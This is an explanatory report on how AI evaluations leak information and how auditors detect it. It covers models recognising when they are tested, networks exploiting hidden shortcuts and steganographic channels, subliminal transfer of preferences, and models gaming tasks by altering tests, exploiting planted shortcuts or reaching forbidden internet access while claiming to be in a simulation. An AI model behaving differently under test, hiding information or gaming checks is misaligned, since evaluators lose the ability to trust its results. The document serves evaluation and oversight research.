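|---|---|---|---|
| Traits from Reddit comments (Staab) | 85.5% correct | Humans supplied the answers | Humans only |
| Identity from forum posts (Lermen) | 67% of people named; 90% of the names given were right | Hours of work per profile, by estimate | Yes |
| City from street views (Mukherjee) | 50.1% | 7.1%, six volunteers | No |
| Country from street views (Mukherjee) | 81.2% | 36.6%, six volunteers | No |
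| Coordinates in championship rounds (Mao) | 4,352 points out of 5,000 | 4,770, the better of two finalists | No |

The human reference answers are less reliable than the AI scores. In Staab and colleagues' study, the researchers decided the correct answers by reading the comments themselves. GPT-4 agreed with them 85.5% of the time, excluding traits they couldn't infer with reasonable confidence. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for difficult cases, while GPT-4 could do neither. It still got many of the 51 answers that the researchers had found only from the forum's name.

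The volunteers in Mukherjee and colleagues' study were beginners or intermediate players, and their results varied widely. The finalists in Mao and colleagues' comparison were among the best players in the world. They had only a minute per round, but they could mark their guess on a map, while the models had to state coordinates from memory. Current models are almost certainly far better at guessing locations than most people, but it is less clear whether they would beat a champion under equal conditions.

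Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 people who had publicly linked their forum account to their real name, after removing the identifying details. They warn that these people are much easier to identify than most users of pseudonyms. In a second test, on transcripts of interviews with scientists, the agent correctly identified 9 of 33 and got 2 wrong, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports accuracies of 85% to 100% for traits that its system inferred about Reddit users, but its authors likewise decided which inferences were correct.

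*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models could tell where a photograph was taken. They did poorly on ordinary street images but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media. *GeoShield* (2025) cites a privacy-risk study in which OpenAI's o3 identified locations to street level in 60% of cases.

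Withholding web search would do little to stop a model from inferring where a photograph was taken. When Mao and colleagues gave 13 models a search engine, only 7 improved on the championship rounds and 4 on a second set of locations. Some models used up their steps on searching and never answered. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher when it stayed at its starting point (4,646 points) than when it could explore. Most of what it needed was in its training and a single view of vegetation, road markings and buildings, each of which would fit many places on its own.

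Deleting obvious clues from text makes personal details harder to infer, but doesn't prevent it. Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the commenters' locations fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best when people had stated the fact outright, but accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on the traits the researchers had found hardest to infer.

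### Recognising a test

A system may infer that somebody is testing it, even if no file contains that information. The clue may be that the question is unusually tidy, that the company is obviously invented, or that the person asking seems to know the answer already. In an extreme case, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each one was a test. The AUC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones. Li and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used 1,000 transcripts and found AUCs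 of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks.

Some of this apparent skill comes from the way researchers assemble the transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real-use transcripts that all six had produced. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores, when it should have accounted for none. A judge could therefore gain or lose accuracy by recognising the writer's style. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge, and offer a statistical correction for when there aren't enough.

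A transcript's format is also a clue to whether it is a test. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agents' tasks. A judge that called every chat a test would get an AUC of about 0.60. The best models reached 0.89, so they must be using much more than the format.

These figures are for models that were asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. Evaluators can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, but models don't always write this down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that researchers can tell tests from real use by reading a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing those activations changed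 how models behaved in safety tests, which is good evidence that recognizing a test can affect the results.

How much it affects them depends on two differences. Suppose a system misbehaves at rate b₁ when it takes the situation for a test and b₀ when it doesn't. Let r_T be the share of tests it recognises and r_U the share of real conversations it mistakes for tests. Then the rate of misbehaviour in real use exceeds the rate in testing by

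(r_T − r_U) × (b₀ − b₁).

For example, Marlow & Pike's assistant might reveal a colleague's salary in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 10% of the others. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 1.9%, while the true rate in the office is 8.2%. If the assistant behaves the same whether or not it classifies a conversation as a test, its ability to recognise tests does not distort the result.

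A model may also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences, as Anthropic's newer models may have done in the company's simulated exercise. A model that recognises a test of ability might deliberately do badly or look for the answer key. An evaluator can't determine from recognition scores which of these has happened. Still, a good result is weaker evidence about real use if models can easily recognise the test.

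### Is the signal real or an artefact?

Many of these findings are arguably about datasets, not about people or places. Knees hold no record of whether someone drinks beer, and Hill's network would probably fail at a clinic outside the study, which is a fair objection to using it to predict anyone's diet. But on the study's own X-rays, the network can use clues about where and when a clinic took each one, and its test score will include any advantage this gives. Whether a signal is real or an artefact matters when someone wants to know if the system can make the same inference elsewhere.

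The most direct check is to test the system on data from another hospital. Race prediction from chest X-rays passed this check, but race prediction from heart ultrasound failed it. Passing rules out a quirk of one hospital as the explanation, but not a practice that many hospitals share. If radiographers everywhere tended to use different settings for different groups of patients, the system could still predict race at a new hospital from the effects of those settings, not from anatomy, and a diagnostic system used in those hospitals would have access to the same signal.

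An evaluator who suspects a particular shortcut can test how well it predicts the outcome alone, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospital. She can then balance the data so that the shortcut no longer helps predict the outcome. Zech and colleagues built sets of 20,000 patients from two hospitals, varying only how common pneumonia was at each. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals it had trained on. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one of them, the network scored higher on new images from those two hospitals but not on Indiana's.

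Balancing can also explain a difference between groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why networks that detect a collapsed lung did better for one sex than the other. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, which treats the condition and is easy to see on an X-ray. With the natural mix of drains, the gap between the sexes was highly significant (p < 0.001). When the researchers made drains equally common among men and women, it was no longer significant (p > 0.1), so the drains probably caused a large part of the gap.

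Removing a suspected clue is less reliable than balancing it, because the system may have others. When Hill and colleagues tried to block one shortcut, their networks learned another. Even without retraining, a system with many clues performs almost as well after losing a few. In the warehouse example, deleting 10 of the 100 clues would reduce the typical odds from 3,325 to 1 to about 1,478 to 1, and the score would barely change.

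Language models might also have scored well by remembering the answers, since the GeoGuessr championship was broadcast publicly and its locations and answers could have been in their training data. Mao and colleagues checked this with 80 locations they chose themselves. The 23 models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, and 19 scored higher on the new locations, so memory of the broadcasts is unlikely to explain the results.

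Hill's study also suggests an easy way to check other datasets: train the same kind of network to predict something the inputs shouldn't be able to reveal. If it succeeds, the data contain shortcuts, and the evaluator should also be suspicious of the network's more plausible predictions. She learns less from a failure, because a dataset that doesn't reveal who drinks beer may still reveal which hospital the data came from.

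## Why can nobody list everything a system could exploit?

Nobody can list everything a system could exploit, because whether something is usable depends on the system as well as on its surroundings. Two experiments showed this more than twenty years ago. In both, a computer program improved electronic circuits by trial and error, and some of the circuits came to depend on things the experimenters had never thought of as inputs.

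### A circuit that used unconnected parts

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, wanted a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can rewire at any time. The circuit could use a 10 × 10-cell corner of the chip, with one input, one output and no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly, and many people thought the task was impossible.

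A string of 1,800 bits determined each design. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, and played ten half-second tones at two frequencies. It scored each design by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It then kept the best design and produced 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the better designs. After about 4,100 rounds, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

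Thompson then traced the wiring and found that only about half of the circuit had a connection that could affect the output. To find which cells the circuit needed, he had a program freeze cells at a constant value, one at a time, and unfreeze any whose freezing made the circuit perform worse. The circuit needed only 32 cells, but some of these had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

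Temperature also affected the output. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but its output was no longer completely steady when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. An engineer asked to list everything that could affect the output would naturally start with the wiring diagram, which shows neither the temperature nor the influence of the unconnected cells.

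### An oscillator that became a radio

Layzell wanted ten transistors to produce a signal that oscillated at 25 kHz, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Transistors are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance, so he also rewarded circuits for a strong output, even if it was only noise (Bird and Layzell, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*).

Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators, but some circuits that did not oscillate also scored highly. When Layzell examined these circuits with an oscilloscope, he saw weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuits seemed to be picking up radio waves from nearby PCs and amplifying them. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, during which the radio signals were steady enough to score well. In many of the circuits, the output voltage rose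 when someone brought a hand close.

Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working when Layzell disconnected the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, because current was flowing through it. Even a careful experimenter would be unlikely to list the soldering iron as an input.

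A language model that exchanges only text with its surroundings has far fewer physical ways to get information than a bare circuit does. But data can also carry information that nobody meant to include.

### Details hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a method for converting images from one style to another. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded them for producing realistic images and for recovering the original photograph after a round trip through both networks. These goals conflict because a realistic map leaves out details needed to recover the photograph, such as the colour of a roof.

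The recovered photographs contained details that the maps seemed to lack. One original photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the recovered photograph had the dots in the right places. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast within small areas of the map, they found patterns in regions that had looked blank. The photo-to-map network had learned to encode the missing details in a faint signal, which the map-to-photo network had learned to decode.

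They confirmed this by adding noise to the maps. Random changes of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small for people to see, altered the recovered photograph almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, which suggests that most of the hidden information was in the map's finest detail.

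### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
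2. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

In one of their tests, the untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%, but only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small addition to them. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of this kind of training.

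Researchers later found that subliminal learning isn't limited to LoRA. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) produced the preference by altering the teacher's internal activations instead of its instructions, and the preference reached students even when the researchers trained all of the students' weights. With the original method, they found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of a small model.

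Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested that the teacher and student must start from the same weights for a preference to pass between them. Tang and colleagues found that preferences can also pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but usually much more weakly. They looked at students whose preference was stronger than that of any control student. The control students had learned from a teacher without the preference. In one family of small models, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data.

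Sometimes much of the signal was in how often each number occurred. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The students still showed 40–92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. A person who read all 10,000 replies would find no mention of an animal, and checking the number frequencies would help her only if she knew what to compare them with.

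### Why a list is always incomplete

An open environment has no fixed list of inputs. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only the stimuli its programmer has specified, whereas a physical device can respond to anything that affects it. Something in the room becomes an input once a circuit responds to it, and nobody can know in advance what those inputs will be. Similarly, an office assistant connected to live email may receive a message tomorrow that nobody has written yet.

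Closing the environment solves this problem, but still leaves far too many possible uses to list. Suppose an assistant sees only five yes-or-no facts about an order, such as whether the customer is new and whether the order arrived on a weekend. These facts can occur in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A rule for deciding whether to hold the order answers yes or no for each combination, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Adding a sixth fact raises this to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion. Thompson's 1,800 bits allowed 2¹⁸⁰⁰ designs, a number with 542 digits, and his program tried at most about 250,000 of them.

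With five facts, the evaluator can still find the best rule without listing them all. To check whether the facts reveal which warehouse packed an order, she can make a table with 32 rows and count how many orders in each row came from each warehouse. With 40 facts, the table would have more than a trillion rows, nearly all of them empty. She also has to think of the warehouse question before she can check it.

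A system can also combine sources, so checking them one at a time isn't enough. For example, it can multiply headcount by average salary to get the wage bill. Twenty files can be combined in more than a million ways, including 190 pairs.

Even a complete list for one model may be wrong for the next. Tang and colleagues trained several saved versions of a small model on the same teacher's numbers. When the teacher was based on an early version, its numbers gave later versions a stronger preference than they gave the early version. An evaluator who tested only the early version would have underestimated the numbers' effect on later ones.

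### Features people don't notice

People tend to list the features they find meaningful. If asked what a model could use to recognise a dog, they might suggest its ears, tail and fur. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that image classifiers can also learn a great deal from features that people don't see.

The researchers took photographs from a standard training set and altered each one slightly, so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat", so to a person the whole collection seemed wrongly labelled. They trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

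| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%. In the version with random labels, a small part of the accuracy may come from visible features, because the alterations can change these slightly too. Visible features can't explain the accuracy in the last row, where every altered dog might be labelled "cat". A classifier that learned from those dogs' ears and tails would do worse on the ordinary photographs, so this one must have learned mostly from the faint patterns.

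*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes how useful these patterns are. Li and colleagues tested the patterns with four training methods, three of which learn from images without labels. On CIFAR-10, the method that did worst with the faint patterns reached only 31% of the accuracy it had with full images. With features people can see, the worst result was 79%. Li and colleagues therefore regard the faint patterns as shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This is a good reason not to assume that every model uses them, but it makes listing what a system could exploit harder, because the evaluator would need to know how each model learned as well as what its inputs contain.

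### Limiting a channel without listing its uses

An evaluator can limit what a system learns without knowing how it might use the information. A channel that carries *k* bits can send at most 2ᵏ different messages, so it can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases, whatever the system does with it. For example, one yes-or-no answer from the payroll department lets an assistant divide the staff into at most two groups.

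This also limits how well the system can guess a secret. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability *p* after receiving a *k*-bit message. Without the message, it could pick one of the 2ᵏ possible messages at random and guess as if it had received that one. It would pick the true message with probability 1/2ᵏ, so it would guess correctly with probability at least *p*/2ᵏ. The message can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2ᵏ.

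If an assistant is trying to identify one of 10,000 equally likely employees, three yes-or-no answers can raise its chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000. Fourteen answers have 16,384 possible combinations, which is enough to identify any of the employees, so an evaluator who allows one answer a day will have allowed enough within two weeks. If other clues have already given the assistant a 25% chance, two more answers could be enough to make it certain.

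The limit has little practical use when the channel is large and the secret is small. If each of the 10,000 replies in the wolf experiment contained ten three-digit numbers, the training data could carry almost a million bits, while picking out one animal from a thousand takes only about 10. The areas that looked blank in Chu and colleagues' maps also had plenty of room for the missing details.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, studied a simpler form of subliminal learning in which a teacher model learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student model sees only random noise and learns to match extra outputs of the teacher that have nothing to do with digits, but it still becomes much better than chance at recognising digits. They show mathematically that the number of extra outputs limits how much of the skill can pass to the student, and their experiments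 supported this. An engineer can therefore weaken the transfer by reducing the number of extra outputs, without knowing what each one carries.

A limit covers only the channels the evaluator has counted. Thompson's circuit had one input and one output, but the temperature of the room also affected it. In software, a reply that can arrive early or late carries more than one bit, even if its text is only "yes" or "no". Disrupting a known signal restricts a system less than limiting the channel does. JPEG compression destroyed the hidden details in the maps, but a compressed image still holds many bits, and networks trained with compression might learn to hide the details in a form that survives it.

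### Listing, bounding or sampling?

Evaluators can list the sources they know about, bound the information that reaches the system, or run the system many times and see what it uses. Each method depends on different assumptions about the environment.

| Strategy | What it assumes about the environment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Its contents stay fixed, and people can recognise what matters | Unexpected sources, combinations and faint patterns |
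| Bounding | Every route to the system passes through a point the evaluator controls | Routes she didn't count, and secrets small enough to fit within the limit |
| Sampling | The trials resemble later use, and the environment stays much the same | Rare uses, and uses that only a later system would find |

*VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a flaw in a software component is exploitable, mostly uses bounding. Each agent works in a container separate from the answers, with one snapshot of the code and no history of changes, so the benchmark's designers don't have to predict which old change might give an answer away. But the container doesn't limit web search, so the designers had to check separately whether the published code changes behind the tasks revealed the answers. They found no meaningful evidence that they did.

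Evaluators need a rule for when to stop sampling. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests telling an agent to cheat and giving it a budget, such as $10,000. If the agent spends the money without compromising the test environment, the evaluator treats the environment as effectively secure. This is a reasonable standard for deciding how much to spend on protection, but a better or cheaper agent might succeed next year with the same budget.

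The paper also recommends *canaries*, random values hidden where an honest system has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's output, the evaluator knows the agent reached a forbidden place, even if she doesn't know how. But an agent that reads the value without repeating it would go undetected.

Bounding is the best choice when the system needs very little from a sensitive source. If Marlow & Pike's assistant only needs to know whether a department is over its salary budget, the firm can keep the payroll file on a separate machine and send the assistant one yes-or-no answer a month. The assistant could not reconstruct everyone's pay from twelve of these answers a year, although it might learn something about one person if a department has only one employee. This would not work for supplier research, which requires reading thousands of web pages. The evaluator has to sample instead,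 and listing the sources she expects the assistant to use makes unexpected ones easier to spot.

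## How can auditors find sources they did not think of?

Auditors can search the test environment and the record of what the system did there. They can also remove what a task should require and see whether the system still succeeds. This can expose a leak even if they don't know where it is.

### Checking the environment before a run

An *access inventory* is a list of everything the system can read or connect to when the test starts. The auditor should build it from inside the environment, using the system's own account and permissions, rather than from the test plan, which may be wrong. She lists the files, tools, stored passwords, saved memory and network connections, then searches them all for the expected answers. This search would probably have found the Cybench solution that CAISI discovered in a configuration file.

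The inventory should also include the full text the model receives at the start. This text can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each contribute part of it (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026).

Searching for the exact text of an answer won't find it if it is reworded, encrypted or split between files. An inventory also misses information that appears only after the system acts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, a benchmark whose error messages displayed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed only later that the path revealed the model was being tested.

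An *access check* compares the access an AI system is supposed to have with the access it actually has. The auditor opens every source that the instructions describe as available, then tries to reach everything they rule out and confirms that each attempt fails. She has to do this from every machine the system could control. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the open connection was on machines the models accessed during the exercise, so a check from only their starting point might have missed it. Anthropic thinks that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the fault sooner. But an access check covers only the routes the auditor tries, and a connection can change after she tests it.

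### Reading what the system did

A network log records each connection a machine makes, usually with its time, destination and size. It doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it can show that a script downloaded something even if the script's output never reached the transcript. But most web traffic is encrypted, so the log often shows the site but not the page. If an agent visits an approved code-hosting site, the auditor may not be able to tell whether it downloaded a package or the published fix. She also needs a log of file operations to detect answers that were already on the machine.

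Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to analyse transcripts because benchmark designers can't anticipate every shortcut. They recommend recording the system's inputs, each action and its result, and how the grader marked the final answer. The reviewer also needs the instructions, because opening a file may be allowed in one test and forbidden in another.

Nobody can read every transcript of a large test, so Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling successes that took suspiciously few steps and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Keyword searches are less reliable. The team searched for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and missed clear refusals that used other words. They also suggest having an AI model sort behaviour into categories, including an "other" category that requires an explanation. Shortcuts nobody has seen before are most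 likely to appear in that category.

### CAISI's transcript reviewer

CAISI built a reviewer from AI models to search its old test logs for cheating, and improved it in a loop:

1. It started with deliberately over-sensitive rules, such as flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the known one.
2. People checked the flagged passages, which the reviewer identified by message number, and saved their verdicts for testing later versions.
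3. Several AI models reviewed transcripts independently. CAISI used their disagreements to find unclear rules and rewrite them.
4. CAISI gave the models the known solutions, told them whether each attempt had succeeded, and added examples of what they should and shouldn't flag.

It made sense to begin with too many flags because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, while a rule that is too narrow can miss a whole type of behaviour. The reviewer was much more reliable when given the solutions, especially on hacking challenges, where designers hide the answers in so many ways that a legitimate solution can look like a trick. The final version still combines several models' verdicts, so one model's occasional mistake matters less.

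Flagging every solution that differs from the official one is especially useful for finding unexpected sources, because auditors don't have to name the source in advance. But this rule would miss an agent that copied the official solution exactly, so auditors should also flag solutions that are suspiciously similar to it, such as the fix that Sonnet 4.6 reproduced along with its original comments.

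A model's explanations can also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its incident transcripts, those that read the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led them to conclude that its actions had no real consequences. Another reviewer that reads only the actions and their results might reduce this problem.

### Anthropic's two searches

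In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It used AI agents for the search because it had many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

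Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, which identify machines on the internet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that passed this filter. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

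The wider search corrected the main weakness of the first one, which depended on Anthropic's beliefs about which runs could have been online. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show that the search was sensitive. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones. The wider search's first stage looked for internet access, so it might not flag a run that used an answer file already on the machine.

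### Planting marker information

*Marker information* is a distinctive detail that an auditor plants in a source so that she can recognise it in the system's output. A canary value shows that the system reached a forbidden place. If each source has a different marker, the auditor can also see which source the system used.

Suppose Marlow & Pike's operating profit was £2.14 million. The auditor keeps that figure in the annual report but changes it to £2.15 million in the marking sheet, £2.16 million in the draft accounts and £2.17 million in the auditor's memo. If the assistant answers £2.16 million, it probably used the draft. She should repeat this with several figures, since one match could result from an arithmetic mistake.

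She can't plant a marker in a source she doesn't know about, but she can detect that one exists by changing the annual report, as in the test based on Harding and Sharadin's idea. If the answer stays at £2.14 million, it may come from the model's training or from a forgotten file, so she should look for such a file too.

Markers can work even when no single document contains the answer, as in Luo and Peng's test with two sources. But a marker may disappear if the system rounds a number or detects that the figure conflicts with other documents. Markers also miss a source that helps the system without supplying any part of its answer, such as a note explaining which method to use.

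Auditors can plant a shortcut instead of a value. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into artificial machine-learning tasks and judged that seven agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. This is strong evidence that agents often take a shortcut when one is available, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether her own test contains one.

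### Removing what the task should require

A *deprivation test* removes the information that should be necessary to solve a task. If the system still does better than chance, it is getting help from somewhere else. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Decide what the task is supposed to require, such as a passage, an image or a folder of accounts.
2. Remove it and leave everything else unchanged.
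3. Work out the best score a system could get without any information about the individual questions.
4. Run the test and check whether the score is higher than luck would explain.
5. Look for the cause in the wording of the questions, the answer options, the training data and any remaining sources.

Researchers used this method on reading tests years before today's AI agents existed. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed the useful information from either the passage or the question in several popular tests. They replaced passages with gibberish that contained the possible answers in random places, and paired passages with randomly chosen questions.

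| Test | Question and passage (%) | Question only (%) | Passage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN news articles | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, a model has to fill in a word missing from a sentence after reading the 20 sentences before it. There are ten options, so random guessing would get 10%. The model did slightly better on verbs without the story than with it, so its score was no evidence that it had understood the story. SQuAD, where the model has to pick out the answer from the passage, held up well. (Its scores give partial credit for overlapping words.)

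A model that gives the same answer every time can score much higher than random guessing would. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes three models that, without images, answered 0 to every question in one task and 3 to every question in another. They scored 51% and 43% because those answers were common. The baseline should therefore be at least the score a model would get by always giving the most common correct answer. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), one model's accuracy fell from 94% to 50% without images, because it answered "no" every time and half the correct answers were "no".

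Suppose the auditor has 100 multiple-choice questions about Marlow & Pike, and answering B every time would get 30 right. If the assistant gets 45 right without access to the accounts, luck is an unlikely explanation, since a system with a 30% chance on each question would score that high only about once in a thousand tests.

### Visual tests without the pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and videos from six benchmarks of visual understanding. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy. Models often described images they had not received.

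The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its score. The questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its advantage over guessing, which is still far too much for a test of vision.

Patterns in a benchmark's questions can help a model answer them. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model they started with was a year older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. An inventory of files would not have revealed these patterns.

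The wording of the prompt affects the result of a deprivation test. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. An ordinary ablation should describe the system's access accurately, but a deprivation test that announces what is missing can understate the leak. An auditor can run the test with and without the announcement and use the higher score.

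Asadi and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. This left only 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. Many of the deleted questions may not have been faulty, because three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one correct answer on 49% of questions. Deleting a model's lucky guesses also makes its remaining score too low, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered test, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering. An auditor could instead ask each question several times without the image, shuffling the options each time, and delete only the questions that a model keeps getting right.

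Seeing the image also helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. In exploratory tests of five models, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that the image added 1.2 percentage points on a set of expert medical questions and 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. An average across benchmarks would not show that the medical questions barely test vision.

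### Repairing code without seeing it

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied deprivation to SWE-bench Verified. They gave models a task's identification number and a few fragments of the bug report, but no code, and then revealed more of the report in stages. Human experts checked each response for details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks produced clear evidence of a leak. The model recalled details of the official fix or its tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

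The leak here is training contamination. The 18% is stronger evidence of it than the 65%, because a good programmer might guess a file's name from the bug report but is very unlikely to guess the exact lines of a fix.

To find out how much this familiarity affected scores, Chen and colleagues reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The changes might have made the tasks harder, so the researchers also applied them to tasks newer than the models. The models needed more steps on those tasks, but their success rates held steady, which suggests that lost familiarity caused much of the original drop.

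A deprivation test can miss a leak that helps only when combined with the removed material. For example, a note reading "use the figure on page 12, not page 9" is useless without the accounts but reveals the answer to a system that has them. A system may also refuse to answer when material is missing, so a low score doesn't prove that it had no other source.

### Setting tasks that nobody can solve

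Auditors can go further by setting tasks that no model can pass honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing the automatic tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. If the correct output was 2, for instance, the changed test might require 3. They told models to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so any pass meant the model had taken a shortcut.

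They also checked that the tasks were unsolvable. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the changed tests on both the official fix and the unmodified code, and discarded any task that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one altered test and 3.4% of those with an added contradictory test.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, but only 2.9% of the equivalent tasks from LiveCodeBench, which involve much less code. Some passes involved changing the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and ask for human help. The pass rate therefore depends on the options a system has as well as its tendency to take shortcuts.

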